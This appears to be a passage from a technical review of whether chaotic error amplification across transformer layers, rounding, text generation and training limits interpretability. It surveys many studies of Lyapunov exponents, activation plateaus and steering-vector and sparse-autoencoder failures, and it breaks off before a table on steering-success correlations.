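Panahi and colleagues' most useful distinction for interpretability is between the total expansion of the hidden state and the part of it that affects the output. In one constructed example, a two-number hidden state stretches a perturbation by a factor of 2.04 at one point, but the output depends on only one of the two numbers, and in that number the perturbation shrinks to 0.42 of its original size. The expansion there doesn't make the output harder to predict, but it does make the full hidden state harder to describe. They also trained a tiny classifier with four layers of four units. After ordinary training, 19.2% of the test points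 they assessed had a larger hidden expansion than the nearest point on the boundary. After fine-tuning to suppress the expansion that doesn't affect the output, only 0.12% did, and accuracy was almost unchanged. Some of the sensitivity inside a network may therefore be unnecessary for its task.

### Single layers and whole stacks

Larger networks look more chaotic, at least in the direction where perturbations grow fastest. Liu, Akashi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks*, calculated the largest finite-time exponent for several trained networks. The exponents were mostly positive for ResNet50, an image classifier tested on 1,000 photographs. For BERT-mini, a four-layer language model tested on film reviews, they were positive both for the whole model and within each layer. Expansion was weaker or absent in untrained versions of the same networks.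 In a small five-layer classifier, the first three layers mostly expanded perturbations, but the network as a whole shrank them.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the "essence of chaos" is present in state-of-the-art networks, which is a strong claim to make from these results. They calculate their exponents from the raw length of a perturbation before and after, without checking whether the state also grew, and BERT-mini is far too shallow for its exponent to establish a long-run trend. *Chaos in reason* also examines how attention, the small network, normalisation and the residual connection each affect the growth of a perturbation, but much of its evidence for chaos concerns the path of generated text rather than changes from layer to layer.

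Farid also followed his two Pythia models through training, using weights that their developers published from many stages. For eight prompts with a context of 16 tokens, he calculated the most that a tiny perturbation to the full residual stream could be stretched, both by each layer alone and by the whole stack of layers. He also calculated a coherence κ, the logarithm of the stretch through the whole stack divided by the sum of the logarithms for the single layers. The table gives the values before and after training, and its last row follows from the whole-stack exponents.

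| | Pythia-70M, 6 layers | Pythia-160M, 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean exponent of single layers, relative to the state | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Exponent per layer of the whole stack, not relative to the state | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Coherence κ | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |
| Total stretch in the worst direction | about 190 → 800–1,200 | about 220 → 1,050 |

Training made every layer more expansive. By the end, a typical layer could stretch some perturbation about tenfold relative to the state, and this number was still rising at the last checkpoint. The total stretch across all layers did not grow to match. In the larger model it was about 1,000, but it would have been in the tens of trillions if the perturbation each layer stretched most had come out in the direction the next layer stretched most.

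The earlier example, in which two layers cancelled each other's stretching completely, is the extreme case. A milder pair shows what κ measures. Suppose the first layer multiplies a perturbation by A and the second by B, where a semicolon separates the rows:

A = [4 0; 0 1]  B = [1 0; 0 4]  BA = [4 0; 0 4]

Each layer stretches one direction by a factor of 4, so the single-layer factors would allow a combined stretch of 16. The product stretches everything by exactly 4, because each layer stretches the direction that the other leaves unchanged. The coherence κ is therefore ln 4 / ln 16, or 0.5. If the second layer were also A, the product would be [16 0; 0 1] and κ would be 1. With twelve layers that each stretch a separate direction and leave the others unchanged, κ would be 1/12, or about 0.08. The trained 160M model, at 0.22, is much closer to this case than to perfect alignment. In a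 space with hundreds of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are nearly perpendicular, so alignment would need a special explanation.

Even a stretch of 1,000 overstates the problem for an interpreter, because it includes the growth of the state itself. Farid corrected only the single-layer exponents for that growth, but his averages allow a rough correction of the exponent behind the 1,000 figure. For the 160M model, that exponent is 0.58 per layer, and dividing it by κ gives an uncorrected single-layer average of about 2.64, compared with a corrected average of 2.17. The difference of 0.47 is the growth rate of the state. Subtracting it from 0.58 leaves about 0.11, so the worst perturbation grows only about fourfold relative to the state over twelve layers. Because the published figures are rounded, the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 10. The same calculation for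 the 70M model gives a factor between 3 and 10.

On this estimate, a description with a 1% error at the first layer would be off by at most about 10% at the last layer, even if the error pointed in the worst direction. But a few very large numbers may dominate the length of the state, and the relative error in the rest of the state could then grow more.

The total stretch after training is also about the same in both models, although one has twice as many layers. This would be expected if the task determines the total and it is split across the layers, as in the toy networks of Storm and colleagues, but two models are far too few to establish a rule.

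Farid's paper is a single-author preprint, and he discloses that an AI assistant helped write and run the code. He leaves open whether the pattern holds in larger models. A relative exponent of 0.11 would matter much more over 80 layers than it does over twelve.

*Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) reports an exponent that would support the argument. Its 96.2-million-parameter language model applies the same self-attention block repeatedly. After training, the model's largest exponent was 0.196 ± 0.016, close to the λ = 0.2 used in the earlier horizon calculation, and the paper interprets this as mildly chaotic. But a repeated block can stretch the same directions every time. Standard transformers have different weights in each layer, and Farid's measurements suggest that this makes a large difference.

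Growth may also be limited to a few directions. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) analysed the full Jacobians of three large language models, not just the largest stretch. They found that early layers mainly rotate perturbations, while late layers mainly stretch or shrink them along fixed perpendicular axes. Training also causes the layers to compress perturbations into a small fraction of the available dimensions. In Clark's random networks, by contrast, perturbations grow in many directions. If errors in a trained model can survive in only a few directions, an interpreter could concentrate on getting those right.

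### Worst-case, average and actual growth

The studies above mostly measure the worst case. Suppose that a stack of layers has a Jacobian J with stretching factors s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_N, one for each of N perpendicular directions. Worst-case growth is s₁. A perturbation in a random direction grows by a root-mean-square factor of

√((s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²) / N)

J multiplies the length of a small perturbation along a unit vector u by ‖Ju‖, which can be anything between s_N and s₁. For example, u could be the direction of the difference between the hidden states of two real sentences.

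The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers per token. Suppose its layers stretched one direction by a factor of 1,000 and left the others unchanged. A random perturbation's component in that direction would typically be about 1/64 of its total length, so the perturbation would grow by a factor of about 16. A perturbation with no component in that direction wouldn't grow.

Worst-case growth can exceed the random average by a factor of at most √N, which is 64 here. Over 32 layers, the two exponents can therefore differ by at most 0.13 per layer. If someone measured a worst-case exponent of 0.5 per layer through all 32 layers of such a model, random perturbations would also have to grow, with an exponent of at least 0.37 per layer. The direction of the perturbation matters most when exponents are small, as the whole-stack figures so far suggest they are.

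The argument for a barrier depends on how fast the explanation error grows in the direction it points. A small worst-case exponent defeats the argument for a given model, since no sufficiently small error can grow faster, but a large one is not enough to support it. An interpretation's errors probably don't resemble random noise, for which average growth would be the right measure. For example, a sparse autoencoder that has failed to learn a feature leaves out a direction that the network uses, and later layers may respond strongly to that direction. The most relevant evidence therefore comes from perturbing models in meaningful directions, by amounts as large as real explanation errors.

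Some researchers choose which direction to perturb for convenience. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" across the layers of a Llama model and, in its example, changes a single coordinate of the hidden state by 0.01 or by 1%. That coordinate is neither the direction the network amplifies most nor one with a known meaning, so it is hard to say what the result implies for an interpretation of the model.

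### Plateaus in the residual stream

Lyapunov exponents describe infinitely small perturbations. In language models, larger ones often have surprisingly little effect until they cross a threshold.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), researchers gradually moved the hidden state after the first layer from its value for one prompt to its value for another. The output hardly changed within certain regions and changed sharply at their edges. Randomly initialised models had no such regions. They emerged during training, and their edges became sharper with more training and in larger models. A path between two prompts typically crossed only one edge, even though hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates switched along the way. Storm and colleagues found a similar pattern, with low sensitivity around ordinary inputs and ridges of high sensitivity where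 the answer changes.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, studied these flat areas, or activation plateaus, in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated the residual stream at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far this moved the state at the second-to-last layer. That state stayed close to its original value for small rotations and moved away at larger ones. They also cite earlier evidence that plateaus become more pronounced when more layers lie between the perturbation and the measurement. If small errors grew exponentially with depth, extra layers would make the plateaus less pronounced.

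They then compared directions. A "pure" direction came from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and a mixed direction combined two pure ones. They fitted an exponent p to the results. It should equal 2 if a network responds only to the overall size of a perturbation, weighted by direction in the ordinary way, and be larger if the network is specially sensitive to the pure directions. The fitted p was about 2.3 for pure directions, smaller but still above 2 for sparse-autoencoder directions, and about 2 for random ones.

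The effect is small. The formula implies that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions must go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far to leave the plateau, which is only about 5% further when p = 2.3. Overall sensitivity varied much more across directions, by a factor of up to about 70 on one measure. Still, the result supports a theory in which models store more features than they have dimensions and have to suppress the resulting interference. Such a network would damp errors that resemble interference but not those that resemble a real feature.

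Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied larger rotations in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They rotated a hidden state from real text through a full circle and measured how strongly a block of a few layers stretched each part of the circle. The stretch was low around the real state and peaked about 90 degrees away. They also found a barrier of high stretch between two real states, but not between artificial states with matching statistics. The height of the barrier alone separated real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

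When Finlayson and colleagues inserted artificial states into a model, later layers gradually processed them more like real ones. The researchers interpret this as error correction, and it is probably the best evidence that trained models actively reduce some errors. But they define a basin as a region where the model stretches perturbations less than it does in the surrounding area, so finding one doesn't prove that perturbations shrink there. Many of the experiments also removed the preceding text to isolate the small networks from attention.

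The pull may not operate at every depth. *Transformer Dynamics* found that states in Llama 3.1 8B returned to their original path after being displaced at the first layer or at layer 7. States displaced at later layers also moved systematically, but towards somewhere else. The researchers call this result preliminary.

Deleting a component is a more drastic perturbation. Researchers call it self-repair when later layers make up for part of what is missing, and Finlayson and colleagues cite McGrath and colleagues (2023) and Rushing and Nanda (2024) as evidence for this kind of error correction. The title of *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) makes a similar claim about neighbouring layers. If layers do undo each other's deviations, that would help explain why the stretch through a whole stack is so far below the single-layer figures.

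Self-repair slows the growth of errors but creates a separate problem for interpretability researchers, who often judge a component's importance by removing it and observing the output. When the rest of the network compensates for the removal, the component looks less important than it was.

### Small pushes and reworded questions

In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) tested whether a simple model can predict the effects of an intervention. They used three sizes of GPT-2, with 12, 24 and 36 layers, and ten classification tasks that included sentiment, toxicity and irony. For each task and layer, they found a concept direction by subtracting the average hidden state for one class from the average for the other. They calculated each layer's Jacobian for the last token of a prompt and compressed it to 32 dimensions. One dimension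 was the concept direction, and the rest were mostly directions that a push along the concept direction would reach in later layers. They multiplied the resulting small matrices to predict how much a push at each layer would change the final concept score.

The researchers tested the predictions by adding and subtracting the concept direction at a strength of 0.1 in the full model, on prompts they had not used to build the linear one. The average correlation between predicted and actual effects across layers was 0.68 for the smallest model, 0.74 for the middle one and 0.997 for the largest. They also used the linear model to calculate how to spread a push over several layers. Equal pushes at all layers often took two to five times as much energy as the calculated ones, measured as the sum of squared strengths, to have the same effect.

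The correlation rose with model size. It should have fallen if chaos made interventions unpredictable, especially in deeper models. For some tasks, pushes at late layers also had the largest effect. Exponential growth along the concept direction would have favoured early pushes, which have more layers in which to grow.

But the test was fairly easy. A correlation measures whether the predicted curve has the right shape, so a linear model that overestimated every effect tenfold would have scored just as well. Nettasinghe and Joseph tried strengths from 0.01 to 0.5, which are much smaller than the usual length of GPT-2's hidden states beyond the first few layers. They changed the hidden state of only the last token, whereas steering usually changes many tokens' hidden states at once. The evidence for improvement with scale comes from three models from a family released in 2019.

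Rewording a question is a more realistic perturbation. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B on 500 multiple-choice questions, each with six reworded versions. When a model had answered the original question correctly, rewording it led to a wrong answer about 8% of the time for Qwen and about 7% for Gemma. Hu and colleagues compared the hidden states for the original and reworded questions at the last token of the prompt.

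Hu and colleagues tried to predict which rewordings would make Qwen fail by multiplying the difference in hidden states at the middle of its 64 layers by the slope of the answer scores. This should work if the rest of the network is roughly linear, but the AUROC was 0.683, compared with 0.869 for a prediction based only on how far ahead the correct answer was before the rewording. So a linear approximation that works for small pushes in GPT-2 can break down for the changes that ordinary rewording causes in a modern model. Hu and colleagues stress that they rejected only this approximation, which used one token and one layer.

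Growth inside the network helped to predict failure. For Qwen, Hu and colleagues combined the original lead with the size of the difference at layer 52 and the factor by which it grew up to layer 54, which raised the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.953. A similar calculation for Gemma over layers 38 to 45 raised it from 0.787 to 0.910. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the layers by looking at results on the same questions. On a second set of questions, Qwen's combined score had an AUROC of 0.926, slightly below the 0.956 for the original lead alone.

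From layer 48 to layer 54, the changes caused by harmful rewordings grew more than those caused by harmless rewordings of the same question. This gap in growth disappeared from layer 54 to layer 56, so the extra growth did not continue to the output. Hu and colleagues explicitly reject the idea that amplification inevitably cascades through the late layers.

They also tested whether the direction of a change matters when its size is fixed. For 72 rewordings that had caused Qwen to fail, they moved the state at layer 54, with ten layers remaining, halfway back towards its value for the original question. This restored the correct answer in 51.4% of cases and raised its lead over the best wrong answer by 2.153 on average. Random pushes of the same length restored 2.8% and changed the lead by 0.013. The effect of a change of this size at this layer therefore depended heavily on its direction.

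## Chaos in rounding error, text generation and training

Researchers report chaos across the layers of a single pass, and also in the arithmetic that runs a model, the text it generates, and the training that produced it. These four processes differ in what changes and in what counts as a step.

| | What changes | One step | What sensitivity would make hard to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Hidden states for one input | One layer | Later hidden states, given an approximate account of an earlier one |
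| Arithmetic | Rounded numbers in memory | One rounded operation | The exact digits of a result |
| Generation | The text so far | One token | The exact wording of the rest |
| Training | The weights | One update | Which network a training run produces |

The processes are nested. As Farid points out, generating one token takes a full pass through the layers, and training changes the layers that every pass uses. Rounding happens in all of them, so a difference can start in one process and grow in another, for example when a rounding error in some layer changes a word.

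### Rounding error

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format, so the order of operations can affect the result. In this format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 because rounding loses the 1, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors don't always add long lists of numbers in the same order, so a model can give slightly different results for the same input.

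Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied this in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They changed the input x by a tiny length ε in a direction v and measured how far the final hidden state f moved per unit of change:

D(ε, v) = ‖f(x + εv) − f(x)‖ / ε

For a smooth function, as ε shrinks, D approaches the factor by which the Jacobian stretches direction v. In the running program, however, the smallest changes vanished in the rounding, and the output stayed identical to the last bit. Slightly larger changes altered a few stored digits, and the resulting rounding differences determined how far the output moved, almost regardless of direction. For much larger changes, such as ε = 0.1, the output responded most to the directions that the Jacobian stretches most. Islam and colleagues call these the constant, chaotic and signal-dominated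 regimes.

They report values of D above a million in the chaotic regime, but this mostly reflects the division by ε. If the output jumps by 0.0001 when the input changes by 0.0000000001, the ratio is a million, although the output has hardly moved. When Islam and colleagues increased the perturbation in tiny steps, the median ratio from one step to the next was exactly zero for both models, while the mean was between about 260,000 and 8.8 million. The final hidden state moved by at most 0.015 in total, and usually by much less. The most likely next token also stayed ahead of the runner-up, with a score 0.54 to 0.98 higher on average. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt set, the smallest lead equalled the average to four decimal places.

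Rounding can make the choice of token erratic when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues altered the input for "The capital of France is" until the top two scores were nearly equal. They then tested a grid of inputs around that point, at most 10⁻⁸ away along each axis, and recorded which token scored highest. Between 15% and 16% of neighbouring grid cells had different top tokens, compared with about 0.25% if a single straight boundary had divided the grid. The researchers had to construct the tie, however, and they note that the top token would normally have a clear lead for this prompt.

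Islam and colleagues say that these results describe the finite-precision program, not the ideal mathematical function. Their experiments support the distinction. The smallest perturbation that changed the output was around 10⁻¹⁰ in all 4,096 directions they tried, although the Jacobian stretches perturbations in some of those directions by a factor of hundreds and shrinks others almost to nothing. They could also recover the network's true sensitivity by averaging. In the most sensitive direction, where the correct stretch factor was 615, a single measurement gave more than 900, while averaging 100 measurements with a little random noise added to the input gave about 600.

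The figure of 615 is more relevant to interpretability than the million. Over Llama's 32 layers, it is an exponential growth rate of 0.2 per layer in the worst direction for this prompt. But it measures growth in the perturbation's raw length, so growth relative to the size of the state must be smaller.

Rounding limits exact reproducibility and adds a small error to any measurement of a hidden state, but that error is usually far smaller than an explanation error of 1%. In a different model, *Chaos in reason* measured how the size of a perturbation in the middle layers depends on its initial size. The two were proportional, with a fitted exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007, until the initial perturbation became so small that 16-bit rounding determined the result. Above that size, the response came from the network rather than from rounding.

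The success of low-precision arithmetic is some evidence against fast growth across layers. Many large models run in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which can change a number by up to 0.4% each time it rounds. If such errors grew at 0.2 per layer relative to the state, they would be as large as the state after about 28 layers, and an 80-layer model would produce noise. An early rounding error stays smaller than the state through 80 layers only if it grows at less than about 0.07 per layer. Rounding errors point in many directions at once, so this is evidence about typical growth and much weaker evidence about growth in the worst direction.

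### How one changed word alters the rest of a text

A language model scores the possible next tokens, picks one and adds it to the text, which becomes its next input. Suppose the model always picks the token with the highest score, a rule called greedy decoding, and that "because" scores 10.2 and "but" scores 10.1. A perturbation that shifts the gap between them by 0.01 has no effect on the text. One that shifts it by 0.2 can replace "because" with "but", which turns a small numerical difference into a different word in the input to every later pass.

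*Chaos in reason* followed this process in a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, using greedy decoding. The researchers added a small random perturbation to the prompt's vectors and compared the original and perturbed runs. In about 90% of pairs, both runs began with the same words. The distance between their hidden states could shrink during this period, which gives a negative exponent. Once the runs produced different tokens, the distance rose quickly and then levelled off.

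A Lyapunov exponent describes steady exponential growth, so it fits this pattern poorly. The researchers found that exponential curves generally matched the data badly and that the jumps kept them from estimating an overall exponent robustly. They instead used the number of tokens before the first different choice. Farid also lists the growth exponent of ordinary generation as unmeasured. Generated text is clearly sensitive to small changes, but the prediction-horizon formula can't be applied without a growth rate.

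Another experiment in *Chaos in reason* shows how much divergence depends on the model's access to the perturbed prompt. The experiment limited attention so that each token could use only a fixed number of recent tokens. With very short windows, the two runs diverged almost immediately. With medium windows they never diverged, because both runs had filled their windows with the same text by the time the perturbed prompt dropped out. With long windows the prompt stayed within the window, and the runs diverged, but later than with very short windows. If steady exponential growth were the whole explanation, a medium window should only have delayed the divergence.

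The same researchers also measured how a small change to one token develops across layers, and the result looks much less like chaos. The change grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Anyone citing the paper as evidence of chaos in language models should therefore say which measurement they mean. The results on generated text come from one small model, though the layer measurements gave qualitatively the same results in a second one.

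Sensitivity in generation would limit how well a long text can be forecast from an approximate description of its beginning. For example, an auditor may be unable to tell from the first hundred tokens whether a model will use a particular phrase a thousand tokens later. The auditor could still explain the phrase afterwards by feeding the exact text up to that point back into the model and studying the computation that produced the phrase. Errors in explaining earlier tokens don't carry over, because each analysis starts from the true text. They matter only if the auditor wants to predict the text without running the model.

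### Feeding averages back into the model

When a model chooses a token, small differences in the probabilities don't affect the next input unless they change which token is chosen. Some recent methods instead give the model an average of the possible tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. If the model assigns 60% to "cat" and 40% to "dog", the next input is 0.6 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.4 times the vector for "dog". A tiny change in the probabilities then causes a tiny change in the next input, and this difference can grow from step to step, as in a classical chaotic system.

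*Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* examines a simplified version of such a loop. The prompt stays fixed, and after it comes a single vector, which the model's output replaces at every step. The rule is therefore the same each time and can repeat indefinitely, unlike the layers of a transformer, so a long-run growth rate makes sense. To first order, one step in the main model changes a small difference δ as follows:

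δ(next) = (1/T) · C · J · δ

J is the Jacobian of the whole network, from the input vector to the final hidden state. C measures how spread out the vectors of the likely next tokens are. T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even as it rises. At very high temperatures, the factor 1/T is so small that all differences shrink. At very low temperatures, a single token usually has nearly all the probability, so C is close to zero. In four long sweeps without steering, chaos appeared only in a band of intermediate temperatures, and at some settings within that band the loop repeated itself instead.

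The chaotic loops amplified small differences at moderate rates. On one map of settings for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the median exponent in the chaotic cells was 0.30, which means differences grew by about 35% per step. Across 19 prompts, the largest exponents ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. In Llama-3.3-70B, the largest exponent in the region examined was 0.64.

The share of chaotic settings depends heavily on which settings are tested. It was 30% and 54% on two detailed maps of the small model and 21% on the map of Llama-3.3-70B, but the researcher picked these regions after seeing earlier scans. On a wider standard range of temperatures and steering strengths, the share was 5.9% to 14.9%, depending on the prompt. Some of these settings may be chaotic only temporarily. Of 192 chaotic cells sampled from the map with the 30% share, 49 settled into a repeating loop within 100,000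 steps.

Steering makes chaos more common in these loops, but the meaning of the steering vector doesn't seem to matter. On one map, a direction built from philosophical sentences made 6.8% of the settings chaotic, while three random directions of the same length made 7.6%, 8.3% and 12.5% chaotic. Temperature alone was enough to cause chaos in 11 of the 14 models that the study scanned without steering. The result is therefore poor evidence that meaningful interventions are especially likely to cause chaos.

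It is also weak evidence for growth across layers. The study divided the growth per step into a part from the network and a part from the readout, which converts the final hidden state into probabilities and then into the next input. In the small model, the readout multiplied differences by about 13 times as much in chaotic cells as in nearly unsteered cells at the same temperature, while the network's contribution was almost the same in both. Steering added growth mainly by spreading probability across several possible next tokens. The loop in this model can't be chaotic without the layers, but they were not the main source of the extra growth.

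Such a loop can amplify rounding errors. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* tested this by running the small model twice from the same start, changing only how the computer grouped the calculations into batches. Even in 64-bit arithmetic, this changed the text in 173 of 192 chaotic loops, compared with 7 of 192 repeating ones. The chaotic runs separated at about the time expected from their exponents. When the computer used identical batch shapes, the two runs matched bit for bit.

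The effect on answers was less clear. Changing the batch size altered 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 256 school mathematics problems when the model used a published method that feeds averages back, but only 2.3% when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning with greedy decoding. However, the model was also much less accurate with the feedback method, answering at most 30% of the problems correctly, compared with 89% for step-by-step reasoning. When the feedback method used only the most probable token instead of an average, changing the batch size still altered 17.6% of answers, so the averaging probably wasn't the main cause. The study also found that ordinary sampled answers to 4,000 multiplication problems were less accurate for prompts that made the feedback loop chaotic, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for difficulty.

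In one case, the loop's most probable tokens followed the same seven-token cycle for 2,000 steps while its exponent remained positive, at 0.091 per step. The exact probabilities never repeated. Chaos limited knowledge of the exact vector, but anyone could have predicted the most probable token at every step. The study stresses that ordinary sampled generation, in which the context grows, is a different system, so none of these exponents applies to it directly.

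### Training runs with unpredictable outcomes

A basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training reaches the same outcome. In simple cases, most starting weights are well inside one basin, and the outcome is uncertain only for those near a boundary. *Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* argues that the basins in neural network training can instead be riddled, meaning that any starting weights in a basin have others arbitrarily close to them that lead to a different outcome.

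The uncertainty exponent φ measures how much it helps to know the starting point more precisely. Take two starting points a distance ε apart, and let f(ε) be the probability that they lead to different outcomes. For small ε,

f(ε) ∝ ε^φ

Halving the probability means dividing the distance ε by 2^(1/φ). That is a factor of 2 if φ = 1 and about 1,000 if φ = 0.1. In the researchers' smallest example, φ was 0.0126, so ε has to shrink by almost 24 orders of magnitude. If φ is zero, greater precision doesn't reduce the probability.

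That example is a network with two hidden units, four weights and eight training points. If both units start with identical weights, gradient descent gives them identical updates, so they stay identical. The sets of weights with this property form a plane that training can't leave. At the high learning rate the researchers chose, the weights move chaotically within the plane. Training draws nearby weights towards the plane on average, but over stretches of 32 updates, small distances from it grew in about 25% of cases. Some starting points, even arbitrarily close to the plane, therefore lead to another outcome, and these points riddle the basin with holes.

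The researchers also trained a 12-layer image classifier on handwritten digits, with half of the labels corrupted. From a grid of about 65,000 starting points, they found 1,772 different destinations, which they identified by the units in the last hidden layer whose weights had vanished. The estimated φ was 0.000 ± 0.002 across ten orders of magnitude in ε. They fixed the order of the training data and used a fully deterministic processor for one set of runs, so random variation can't explain the result. When they then flipped the last bit of individual starting weights, about 61% of the resulting networks reached the same destination, and the rest ended up elsewhere.

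This is good evidence that that classifier is extremely sensitive. The claim that riddling is common in deep learning, including in language models, is more speculative. It rests on similar symptoms in language models, such as large differences between nearly identical training runs. Nobody has measured the uncertainty exponent of a large language model.

Different destinations also need not be different in any way that matters to an interpreter. In the four-weight network, the two main outcomes are a pair of units with equal weights and a pair with exactly opposite weights. The units use the tanh function, and

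b · tanh(ax) = (−b) · tanh(−ax)

so reversing the sign of both of a unit's weights leaves its output unchanged. The two outcomes therefore contain exactly the same functions. In the image classifier, two networks with different vanished units could similarly be the same network with its units in a different order. This won't be true of every pair, since the researchers cite earlier findings that nearly identical runs can produce networks with noticeably different predictions. But counting destinations exaggerates how many different things there are to understand. The researchers also found that performance stayed close to the optimum across runs.

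Even if riddling is common, it limits how well we can predict which network training will produce, which is a separate problem from understanding the finished network. An interpreter starts work after training, when the weights are in a file that anyone can copy exactly. Being unable to predict those weights beforehand doesn't affect how quickly an error in an explanation grows through the layers it describes.

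Riddling could mean that an explanation of one network doesn't fit a second network trained in almost the same way, so researchers might have to repeat much of the work after retraining. It would also complicate experiments that test what a network learned from a particular example by removing it and training again. If flipping one bit can also change the outcome, researchers can't tell from a single comparison whether the missing example was responsible. They would need to compare averages over many runs with the example and many without it.

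## Whether chaos explains why steering and sparse autoencoders fail

Steering vectors and sparse autoencoders often work badly. According to the second premise of the argument, every usable description leaves an error, which the network amplifies. If this is why the tools fail, small changes should have large effects, and the effects should get worse when more layers follow the change. If the network amplifies every small difference, a random change should also do about as much harm as a tool's own error of the same size.

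### How steering fails

The broadest survey of steering failures is *Steering off Course*, by Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025). They tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier studies had tested only a handful of models.

Two of the methods are meant to replace worked examples in a prompt. Given "hot, cold; big, small", a model will usually follow the next word with its opposite. A task vector is a hidden state copied from such a prompt into one without examples. Researchers build a function vector from the average outputs of selected attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) and add it to the hidden state. Da Silva and colleagues tried both on 11 tasks, including antonyms and translation, and counted how often a vector recovered at least 90% of the accuracy that the model reached with five examples. Task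 vectors reached that level in only 35% of model-task combinations, even at the best layer. Function vectors reached it in 20% with the default settings and in 52% after a long search for better settings.

The third method, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the token probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier one. It helped the original Llama 7B and mostly helped Pythia 6.9B, but did little or nothing for most of the other models. Da Silva and colleagues attribute these failures to DoLa's assumption that factual knowledge builds up gradually across layers. In the models they examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rose sharply at the same layer, so the comparison carried little information. Amplification can't explain this failure, because DoLa changes only the final probabilities, not any hidden state.

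If amplified error caused the other failures, deeper models should be harder to steer. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' architectures, including the number of layers, and found no clear pattern to explain the failures. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of the larger models they tested. This is only weak evidence against chaos as the cause, because the models also differed in their training and the researchers lacked the resources to run controlled experiments.

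Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, steered Llama 3.1 8B with features from public sparse autoencoders. Some features behaved as expected. For example, when the researchers strengthened a coffee feature at layer 18, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. But a feature at layer 29 with the automatic label "references to coffee" also responded to the word "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. The feature tracked the letters "coff", as its activity suggested, so the problem was a wrong label and not chaos.

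Ronge and colleagues also report that steering in early layers tended to make the model behave chaotically, while steering in late layers did little. This would fit amplification, since an early push passes through more layers. However, they use "chaotic" in the everyday sense, and their remark is a general impression from examples. A push that was too strong for the early layers could also produce this pattern.

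Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found that steering Llama 3.1 8B changed many of its answers to medical questions without making them more accurate. Liu examined cases of "overthinking", in which the model answers a question correctly in at least 60% of sampled attempts but sometimes gets it wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A linear probe could distinguish these errors from other errors, but only weakly, with 71.6% accuracy compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind.

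Liu tried to correct the errors by using this signal in 29 variants of steering, but none reliably helped on a test set of 1,273 questions. Steering with vectors specific to each type of error lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and steering along a direction shared by all the types lowered it by 12.1 points. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers. The new answers shifted towards one of the multiple-choice options instead of spreading evenly, which suggests a systematic bias. The model also wrote out its reasoning before each answer, so any growth of the perturbation could have happened across generated tokens instead of layers.

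Liu's preferred explanation is entanglement. About 88% of the overthinking direction lies along a more general direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning, so steering along the overthinking direction also disturbs computation that the model needs. When Liu erased the overthinking direction from the hidden state, accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The random directions are an imperfect control, because erasing a direction removes only the part of the state that lies along it, and for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions that is typically just 1% to 2% of the state's length.

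Liu's control test is a better argument against a general barrier. The same kind of steering did affect whether the model refused requests, and the refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the error directions. A limit caused by the network's depth alone should have affected steering along both.

### Does sensitivity predict failure?

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* reports the most direct known test. It uses prompts with one-token answers, such as "2 + 5 =", and steers toward a target answer by adding the difference between the average hidden state for that answer and the average for other answers. It measures success by how much steering raises the target's probability, and compares that increase with three measurements at each layer.

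*Linear accessibility* at a layer is the share of prompts for which the model's final readout gives the correct answer when applied directly to that layer's hidden state. The *probe gap* is how much this share increases when a small trained nonlinear network first adjusts the hidden state. A large gap means the information is present, but not in a form the readout can use.

The third measurement is *sensitivity*, the response to small random nudges mentioned earlier:

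S = average of ‖f(h + αu) − f(h)‖ / α, with α = 0.01 · ‖h‖

Here h is the hidden state, f is the rest of the network up to the output scores, and u is a random direction of length 1. The paper calls this quantity λ, but it differs from the growth rate λ in the horizon formula because it has no logarithm and isn't divided by the number of layers.

The table shows the rank correlations of linear accessibility and sensitivity with steering success across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A correlation of +1 would mean that the measure and steering success rank the layers in the same order, and −1 would mean that they rank them in reverse order.

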